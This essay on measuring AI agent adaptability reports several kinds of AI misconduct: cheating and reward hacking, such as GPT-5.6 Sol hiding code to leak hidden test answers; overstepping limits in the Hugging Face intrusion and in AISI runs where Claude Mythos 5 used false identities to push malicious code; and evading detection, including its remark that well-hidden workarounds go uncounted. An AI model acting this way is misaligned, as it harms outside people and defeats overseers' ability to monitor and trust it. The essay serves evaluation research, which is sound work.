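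Apollo Research ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded how often they succeeded. It then looked for thresholds that could work as an alarm. For example, a developer would want to rely on a rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests". A model that broke this rule would be a miss, because it reached the worrying level of scheming without setting off the alarm.

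At each difficulty level, Apollo Research tried every combination of ten precursor thresholds and ten scheming thresholds. Some combinations produced few misses, but often almost trivially, because the precursor threshold was far below the scheming threshold (0.32 and 0.85, for example). Many combinations with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold produced misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

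Its straight-line fit also did poorly at predicting the scheming scores from the precursor scores. Overall, it rated the predictive power as low to medium, depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were "neutral or actively misleading".

The hard precursor tests failed largely because each depended on one unusual insight. Models rarely have reason to suspect that something is altering their output, so even very capable ones often did not check, and scored 0. If 18 of 22 models score 0, for example, the test cannot distinguish among those 18, however much they differ in scheming, and an alarm based on it would not go off for any of them. Testers of adaptability risk the same problem if they hide an obstacle so well that only a few agents can pass, because the test then cannot rank the rest until agents improve.

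General capability may account for much of the remaining link. Its correlation was 0.816 with the precursor scores but only 0.412 with the scheming scores, and the latter was not statistically significant. If general capability were the only connection between the two sets of scores, their expected correlation would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, and the precursors would explain about 11% of the variation in scheming. Apollo Research says the link with scheming is weaker partly because those tests measure propensity as well as capability.

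This difference may also help explain why Brown and colleagues got a much better result, since SWE-bench and their proxy tests both measure ability. Unsanctioned actions also depend on propensity, so Apollo Research's scheming tests are probably the closer parallel. The parallel is still imperfect, because self-reasoning and theory of mind are not adaptability, and the scheming tests measured behaviour in artificial situations.

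Apollo Research calls its work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. It says that both its precursor tests and its later tests could be much better, and that other precursor tests might not share the problem. Its prediction exercise was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because Apollo could already see which later tests were most predictable. It recommends testing the capability of interest directly where possible. Direct testing may not be possible for the most dangerous forms of autonomy.

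### Rankings on hidden tasks

An adaptability test may rank agents differently when its obstacles change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by IBM researchers, proposes judging agent benchmarks by how well their rankings carry over to new tasks. It calls this "predictive validity", meaning the correlation between agents' ranks on one set of test tasks and their ranks on another. This is narrower than predicting what agents do in the world.

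*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built agents for industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. The contest had separate tracks for planning the work and carrying it out. Each team could see its score on 11 scenarios during the contest, and the organisers then ran its best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.13 for the 13 entries on the execution track and 0.69 for the 20 entries on the planning track.

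Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance", but the data are too limited to support that conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation, so a moderately positive correlation is still possible. The paper treats the result as "suggestive only".

The raw scores could also vary a lot by chance. The leader on the execution track fell from 72.73 to 45.45, or from eight successes to five in 11 scenarios, and two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64, or from five successes to seven. An agent with an even chance of succeeding on each scenario would get between three and eight successes about 93% of the time, and all of these scores are within that range. The 13 public scores also took only five distinct values, so there were many ties.

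All the entries used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and the teams could change only part of the surrounding software. The agents were therefore more alike than agents built on different models would be, and correlations are usually weaker when there is less variation. A weak model and a much stronger one might still rank in the same order on both sets of tasks. The contest is better evidence about choosing among similar agents than about whether large gains in capability carry over from one set of tasks to the other.

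The planning track gives firmer evidence of a different problem. The rankings agreed fairly well, but average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios. Some of the drop may be because the hidden tasks were harder. The organisers had also selected each team's best public entry, and the best of several attempts tends to include some luck that does not repeat. An adaptability score would have the same bias if a developer adjusted an agent's harness until the agent did well on the published obstacles.

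*Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports no new experiments and acknowledges that the existing evidence is too limited to confirm its position. It cites wider comparisons by Bandel and colleagues, who found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. The 0.95 that Brown and colleagues found looks unusually high by comparison, although they correlated scores instead of ranks.

The paper proposes three checks that researchers could adapt for tests of how agents handle obstacles. The easiest is to split the tasks at random and see whether both halves rank the agents alike. Failing this check casts serious doubt on the score if the test has enough tasks to make chance an unlikely explanation, though passing it proves little. A harder check is to rank agents on several kinds of task and see whether the order holds for another kind. Agents that cope well with missing files and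 read-only folders might be no better than others at dealing with an expired login. The hardest check is to change the wording and irrelevant details while keeping the problem the same. An agent whose score drops sharply when a folder is renamed has probably learned more about the test than about handling obstacles.

Noisy tests cannot correlate strongly even when they measure the same thing. In classical test theory, the highest correlation to expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 should correlate at no more than 0.5. Researchers should therefore measure reliability with repeated runs before they reject an adaptability score because it correlates weakly with another test.

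### Scoring forbidden workarounds

The way a test treats forbidden workarounds can change its results more than the choice of comparison test. Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks with unexpected obstacles. The first completes 50 by permitted routes and gives up on the rest. The second completes 45 by permitted routes and 40 by forbidden ones, such as borrowing another person's login, and gives up on 15. Their scores depend on what testers do with the 40:

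| Treatment of forbidden workarounds | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 45% |
| Leave out | 50% | 75% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 85% |

The second agent is better at getting past obstacles and more likely to cause harm, but it comes last if forbidden workarounds count as failures. In a group of similar agents, a strict score could correlate negatively with unsanctioned actions. A developer might conclude that adaptability makes agents safer, when the correlation arose because the scoring rule penalises agents that misbehave.

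METR met this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The scoring problem is the same as for an adaptability score, although the two measures differ because task-horizon tasks need not include an unexpected obstacle. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

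Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

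METR calculated the task horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The longest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

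Still, the scoring rule changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard method. A researcher who correlated these task horizons with another test could get quite different results from the same runs, depending on the rule. Such measurement may not get easier. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

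Other tests reward the behaviour that METR's standard method penalises. In Apollo Research's filter task, a model succeeds by disabling part of a safety filter. The model is told to do this in the easy version, but in the hard version it has to work out that the filter is in the way and decide what to do about it. Disabling part of the filter is therefore arguably unauthorised in the hard version, but it still counts as a success. If researchers compare such a test with one that counts forbidden workarounds as failures, a low correlation may show only that the two tests have opposite scoring rules.

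Counting every success does not solve the problem either, because an agent that completes 85 tasks by permitted routes gets the same score as the second agent in the example. As with real-world outcomes, testers need to record the route, and they should report permitted successes, forbidden successes, failed forbidden attempts and decisions to stop separately. Sorting the routes takes judgement, and language models may be poor at it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an industrial benchmark on which agreement involving a language-model grader reached 0.61, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts.

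Testers also need to find out whether the second agent could have completed the 40 tasks in which it used forbidden workarounds without breaking the rules. It may have been unable to find a permitted route, or it may have taken the forbidden one because it was quicker. Testers can rerun those tasks with the forbidden route blocked and a permitted one still open. If the agent then succeeds in 30 of the 40, the strict score of 45% greatly understated its ability to adapt within the rules.

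All of this depends on noticing the forbidden workarounds. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse misconduct. METR says it might become more concerned if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An undetected workaround counts as a permitted success under every scoring rule, so an agent that hides its methods well would look both highly adaptable and well behaved.

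## Using incident records as the outcome

Close agreement between two tests does not show what agents do when nobody is testing them. Incident records describe what agents did, sometimes to people who had no part in any test. To use these records as the outcome, researchers collect events, remove duplicates, record the obstacle in each event and how the agent got around it, add the model's name and earlier adaptability score, and divide the number of events by exposure. Collecting and sorting events is well under way, but researchers have hardly begun to add scores and divide by exposure.

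### From posts to a rate

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looked for reports of misbehaving AI agents on the social network X. It searched for posts that mentioned AI, described misconduct or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9.

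The score measures how strong the evidence is that an AI system schemed or did something related, such as ignoring an instruction. A claim without evidence gets 2. Unusual behaviour gets 4 if the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible. A post gets 5 only if it contains a transcript or screenshot of behaviour better explained by misconduct than by an ordinary mistake. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5.

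Popular stories produce many posts, and one agent's deletion of a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895. The researchers grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that named the same product and kind of action within 60 days, and inspected every group of three or more. This left 698 incidents. Grouping can combine separate incidents or count the same incident more than once. The software combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data, which the researchers then split. They also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although by their own description one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another was a follow-up to a second case. A few such errors have little effect on a total of 698, but they could greatly change the count for a model with only five incidents.

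Coding the incidents for obstacles, using the sheet described earlier, would shrink the collection because some incidents don't seem to involve one. In two incidents, an agent clearly met an obstacle. One agent was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. The other lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. But the chatbot Grok told a user for months about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers, and no obstacle seems to have prompted it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored posts for misalignment and concealment rather than obstacles, so it is unclear how many of the 698 incidents bear on adaptability.

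To link an incident to an adaptability score, researchers need the exact model version, its harness and the date of the event, but a screenshot may show only a brand name. The score must also predate the event. Researchers should start with a list of scored agents and then look for incidents, so that agents with no incidents stay in the study. If they start with the incidents and look up the scores, they will leave out the adaptable agents that behaved well.

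Dividing incident counts by exposure, such as hours of use, can reverse how agents rank. Suppose one agent has 30 coded incidents in 3 million hours of customer use and another has 12 in 400,000 hours. The first has 10 incidents per million hours and the second has 30, so the second ranks worse despite having fewer incidents.

### How events enter the records

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor draw heavily on news reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. These cover AI harms of every kind, and only some involve misbehaving agents. In an earlier roundup, Atherton (2025) notes that some events surface or get processed late, so a study that stops collecting records on the last day of its observation period will miss some events from that period.

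The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 16,358 incidents and hazards by the OECD's count, but its entries do not correspond to single events. It lists an open letter about AI and job losses as a hazard. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry for nearly 700 cases from X, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry for more than 300 later cases. Counting entries would give these roughly 1,000 events the same weight as two news reports of borrowed logins.

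Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. They argue that journalists prefer stories with a human angle and measurable harm, while most of the misconduct reported on X was technical and did limited damage. This is a serious gap for an adaptability study, because an agent that bypasses a read-only folder rarely makes the news.

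Collecting from X fills part of the gap, and the numbers grew quickly. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore grew faster than talk about the subject, but that does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave. The rise is the product of three changes:

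growth in incidents = growth in use × growth in reporting × growth in the rate per hour of use

If, for example, people used agents three times as much and became 1.5 times as likely to post a good screenshot of an incident, the rate per hour would have grown by only about 9% (4.9 / (3 × 1.5) ≈ 1.09). Several new agent products came out during those months, and the researchers say that wider adoption, more capable models, changed reporting habits or changed propensities could each explain the rise.

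The count also depends on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would leave 182. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. But the researchers had picked those posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one post in 200 in the full collection reached the threshold. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the rest, that would be about 365 posts, or two-fifths of the 895 that reached the threshold. A constant error rate could inflate the total but could not explain the growth in incidents, because false alarms would have risen only as fast as the number of posts.

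A subtler problem is that under the rule, scorers must treat doubtful cases as "mundane error". When a weak model deletes the wrong files, incompetence is a good explanation, so the post gets a low score. The same deletion by a strong model looks more deliberate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the innocent explanation to become less plausible as models improve. Adaptability scores could then correlate with incidents partly because scorers judge capable agents more harshly. Hiding the model's name and coding only the action would reduce this bias.

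The think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) calls the July figure a record. But the original study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so the two series probably can't be compared or joined into one trend.

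### METR's collection

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Alongside the report, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct.

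Each incident has two ratings, overreach and deceptiveness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for instance by breaking out of an isolated environment or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness concerns the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from agents that stay within the task to agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

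Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs. Overreach is closest to the unsanctioned actions that an adaptability study would count. Its four tiers would work as severity grades, but the finer ratings within each tier would not, because a language model bases them on how hard the same action would have been for a human. A more capable agent therefore gets a higher rating almost by definition.

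METR did not design the collection to measure how often incidents occur. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has seven times as many incidents as OpenAI, more likely because it publishes longer accounts of its models' misconduct than because its models behave worse.

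### Reports that the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents could make records less dependent on journalists, X users and company goodwill. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. But an amendment has moved the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

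Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public has no right to see the individual reports, but the office is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

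None of these laws yet gives researchers public incident records to code. Anonymous summaries would not help much, because a study needs to know which model was involved. California's law also covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so it would rarely capture an agent that uses a colleague's login without permission. Legal reports may eventually supply good data on realised harm, but researchers will have to find data on most unsanctioned actions elsewhere.

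### The incidents of July 2026

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests that affected outside systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, began on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The OpenAI models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI later said the models had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

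According to METR's August report, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. A coder could record this as one incident, 700 or 17,600. For comparing agents, one is the most defensible count, because the agents were coordinating and their decisions were far from independent.

A later incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and has found no real-world harm from them.

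In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, refers to a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people during these tests. All the Anthropic actions came from Mythos 5, so that was almost certainly the model. On the coding sheet, with two rows added for linking the event to a score, the case looks like this:

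| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Claude Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards off and internet access on |
| Obstacle | Unclear. In a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, but the press account does not link this to the case |
| Foreseen? | Unclear |
| Route taken | Used false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and contacted other people directly |
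| Authorisation | Not addressed: the instructions did not rule out deceiving outsiders. Unsanctioned, because it affected people outside the task. The system allowed it |
| Result | The attempt failed, with no known loss |
| Who stopped it? | A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery |
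| Exposure and earlier score | 122 runs across seven models. No earlier adaptability score attached |

The obstacle in this incident is unclear, which matters because an unsanctioned action counts towards the main outcome only if the log shows that it followed an obstacle. AISI says that agents acted this way even when a valid solution was available, so some of the 19 actions may have had nothing to do with a failed plan. Identifying those actions requires the logs. IST places the incident at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale, but a coder who records only realised harm would not record it.

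### Ten runs in 122

The AISI case at least has a denominator. Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. A standard way to get an interval for a proportion p from n runs is Wilson's formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082, n = 122 runs and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The calculation counts runs instead of actions because several actions in one run may come from a single decision.

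The formula also assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with credentials that agents in later runs found and used. Several runs also had the same faulty prompt. If the data therefore held only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

Pooling the models is a bigger problem. Five of the seven took no unsanctioned action, so 8.2% is an average over agents that behaved very differently. Shivam does not give the number of runs for each model. If AISI divided them about equally, each model had about 17. Sol's two actions came from one or two runs, which leaves eight or nine runs with unsanctioned actions for Mythos 5, roughly half its total. If Mythos 5 instead had 60 runs, its rate was 13% to 15%. Even a model with no unsanctioned action in 17 runs could have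 a true rate of up to about 16%. A study of adaptability would need the rate for each model, which would give it only seven data points, five of them at zero.

TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. That is about 4 in 100,000, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. The difference may not mean that Claude behaved any better, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's agents were supposed to have none and had it only because of a configuration error. Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave Claude no way to reach a live system, so a rate based only on the runs with internet access would be more useful. Anthropic's agents had also been told that they were in a simulation and treated real systems as part of the exercise, though Claude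 Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real one.

### Working with incomplete records

The most common objection to incident records is that almost none have a denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data and say that estimating propensity would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Tests avoid this problem because the number of runs is known, as with AISI's 122. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. But these rates apply only to tests, and developers hold the usage figures needed to calculate rates elsewhere.

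Researchers without usage figures can borrow a method from drug safety. Regulators receive voluntary reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug, so they compare the share of each drug's reports that describe a particular side effect. Suppose agent A has 120 incident reports, of which 40 involve getting past an obstacle by a forbidden route, and agent B has 90, of which 15 do. These workarounds make up 33% of A's reports and 17% of B's. If A has more users, reports of workarounds and of other incidents both increase, and the share stays the same. The comparison fails if the agents have other incidents at different rates. An agent that makes fewer ordinary mistakes will have a higher share of forbidden workarounds even if it uses them no more often, and more adaptable agents may well make fewer mistakes.

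Publicity also distorts the records. After a widely shared story about an agent deleting someone's emails, other users may look harder for similar behaviour and post what they find. Removing duplicates does not correct for this, because the new posts describe separate events. Adjusting for the growth in general discussion is a rough correction at best. A better check would be to drop the weeks after each viral story and see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

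The reports are also self-selected. Eastern Eye (2026) notes that most of the observatory's 2026 cases came from software developers, and that someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. The observatory therefore thinks its figures are too low. This would not distort comparisons between agents if the undercount were the same for all of them, and restricting the study to coding agents with similar users would make it more even. Agents that hide forbidden workarounds well would still be undercounted, because nobody posts about a workaround they haven't noticed.

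Some reports may also be fake. The researchers filtered out jokes and promotions, and they regard links to shared chats as more reliable than screenshots, which people can doctor. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines. Nobody can verify every report there either, but the pattern is still useful. The comparison works better for spotting new kinds of behaviour than for estimating a correlation, because a modest number of false reports about one popular product could change the estimate.

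Companies' discretion over what they disclose is harder for outsiders to correct for. METR let the four developers withdraw silently from its assessment at any point before they approved the release of their information, and let them redact or anonymise what they had shared. It avoided encouraging comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Even so, METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Comparing successive models from one developer would remove some of the bias, as long as the developer's disclosure habits stayed the same. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, but this would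 help only if they also disclosed how thoroughly they had looked for them.

### Linking incidents to earlier scores

None of these records yet includes an adaptability score measured before the incident. The observatory's study has a field for the model, and METR names the models in its public cases, so researchers could try to match incidents to scores. But a quick attempt would mislead. METR's cases from system cards include one for Claude Opus 4.6, seven for Opus 4.7 and 13 for Mythos Preview. If adaptability scores rose in the same order, the correlation would look strong, but it would rest on three data points, with no adjustment for how much each model was used, and on counts that depend on what Anthropic chose to report. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ARC-AGI-3 score, but the games in that benchmark do not disrupt a plan that is working.

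A link between scores and incidents would also not show why the incidents happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into features of the system, such as its training data; features of the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's thinking, such as misunderstanding a request. Public reports usually leave out the agent's reasoning and browser history, so the paper recommends collecting activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Without this information, someone classifying an incident can seldom tell whether the agent got past an obstacle through skill or by mistake.

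After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR then wants them to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. This would require complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and permission to rerun the models in similar situations. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

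Rerunning the models would be especially valuable here. Investigators could put agents with high and low adaptability scores into a contained copy of the situation that led to the incident and see which attempt the forbidden route and which succeed. This would still be a test, but one built around an obstacle that had led to harm.

The investigation that followed was much smaller. According to METR's account, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research says OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and that METR took no payment.

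Early accounts held that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but METR's August report concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. A coder who filled in the sheet in July would have recorded a different motive, which is another reason to code the action but not the motive. Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate its incidents too, but METR's *Featured Research*, which lists assessments up to 22 September 2026, does not yet include a report on them.

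## Using deployment data as the outcome

Incident records leave out nearly everything agents do. Deployment logs also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong, routine failures that nobody reported publicly, and obstacles that agents got past by permitted means. With logs, researchers can calculate how often an agent takes a forbidden route and check whether agents with high adaptability scores recover from real obstacles more often than agents with low scores.

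Logs also record exposure, the total time agents run, which can change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), until June 2026 the coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If the number of staff barely changed, agent time more than tripled over the summer.

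Forbidden routes are sometimes better counted per obstacle than per hour. Suppose two agents each take 20 forbidden routes in 10,000 hours. One works under tight restrictions and meets 5,000 obstacles, while the other meets 500. Their hourly rates are equal, but the first takes a forbidden route after 0.4% of its obstacles and the second after 4%.

### What to record

A study of adaptability scores would need at least six counts for each model version and harness:

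| Variable | What coders count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Runs, hours and tool calls (single uses of a software tool, such as running a command) | An agent that splits its work among parallel copies does more in each hour |
| Obstacles met | Necessary steps that failed for a reason the instructions did not mention | People may give better agents harder tasks, which contain more obstacles |
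| Recoveries without help | Obstacles after which the agent finished the task with no hint, permission or repair from a person | The log may end before anyone checks the result |
| Human interventions | Occasions when a person stopped, corrected or redirected the agent, with the reason | People who supervise several agents at once may intervene less in each |
| Requests for permission | Stops in which the agent asked for access or approval | Some products ask for approval by default, whatever the agent would have done |
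| Unsanctioned routes | Refused and completed actions, counted separately, that fit the definition of the main outcome | Actions outside the logged tools leave no trace |

The counts have to come from the same runs, because one count alone can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work of its own accord. In 12% of those stops, it was requesting missing credentials, tokens or access. Asking for access is the permitted response to the failed GitHub login in Claude Opus 4.6's system card. But the breakdown omits how many times Claude Code lacked a credential and carried on, so it cannot show how often the agent asks for a login instead of borrowing one.

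Researchers need to record the reason for each intervention because many have little to do with obstacles. In the same study, people interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed their minds in 5%. A study that counts all interruptions as failures to adapt would count users' changes of mind against the agent.

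### Checking an automatic coder

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so a language model has to label most of them. Comparing a sample of its labels with human ones gives two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real unsanctioned routes that the model flags, and specificity is the share of all other runs that it correctly leaves alone. If researchers know both, they can correct the flagged rate:

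true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an agent takes an unsanctioned route in 0.5% of runs, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The model flags about 1.4% of runs, and roughly seven in ten flags are false alarms. The formula recovers the true 0.5% only if the error rates are right for that agent. If a second agent has the same true rate but writes clearer transcripts, so that specificity rises to 99.5%, the model flags only 0.9% of its runs. Without separate corrections, the first agent appears to take unsanctioned routes over 50% more often than the second. Researchers therefore need a human check for every agent in the comparison.

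A random check of 1,000 runs would include about five unsanctioned routes, too few to estimate the model's sensitivity. Coders can measure false alarms by reviewing flagged runs, but missed cases are hard to find because only about one in a thousand unflagged runs contains one. Researchers can add transcripts from contained tests in which they already know what the agent did. If those cases are more obvious than real ones, though, the model will look more sensitive than it is.

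Anthropic has published some checks of its own classifiers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model labelled the sessions by type of work, and the researchers compared its labels with automatically recorded data. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This tests for false alarms but not for sessions the model missed, and code changes are much easier to verify automatically than breaches of authority.

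Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. For an adaptability study, people could review only the failed step, the instructions in force at the time and the next few actions, which is a much smaller task than judging a whole session.

Labelling errors can also be biased in one direction. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. A validator who relied on such labels would overestimate supervision and undercount the times an agent recovered without help.

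The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing went wrong. "How did the agent exceed its authority?" would therefore be a bad question. A coder should first ask whether it did, with "no" and "unclear" as possible answers.

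### How long Claude Code works before stopping

The February study is the best-known attempt to measure agents' independence in actual use. Anthropic measured the length of each Claude Code turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

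Turn length is a poor proxy for adaptability because an agent can take a long time for good or bad reasons. One agent might work around a broken dependency in four minutes, while another repeats the same failed command for forty. Turns also get shorter when the same model runs faster. Anthropic's Fast Mode produces output 2.5 times as fast, so a 40-minute turn spent entirely on writing would take 16 minutes with no change in ability. An agent that asks for a missing password also ends its turn early, though asking may be what its user wants.

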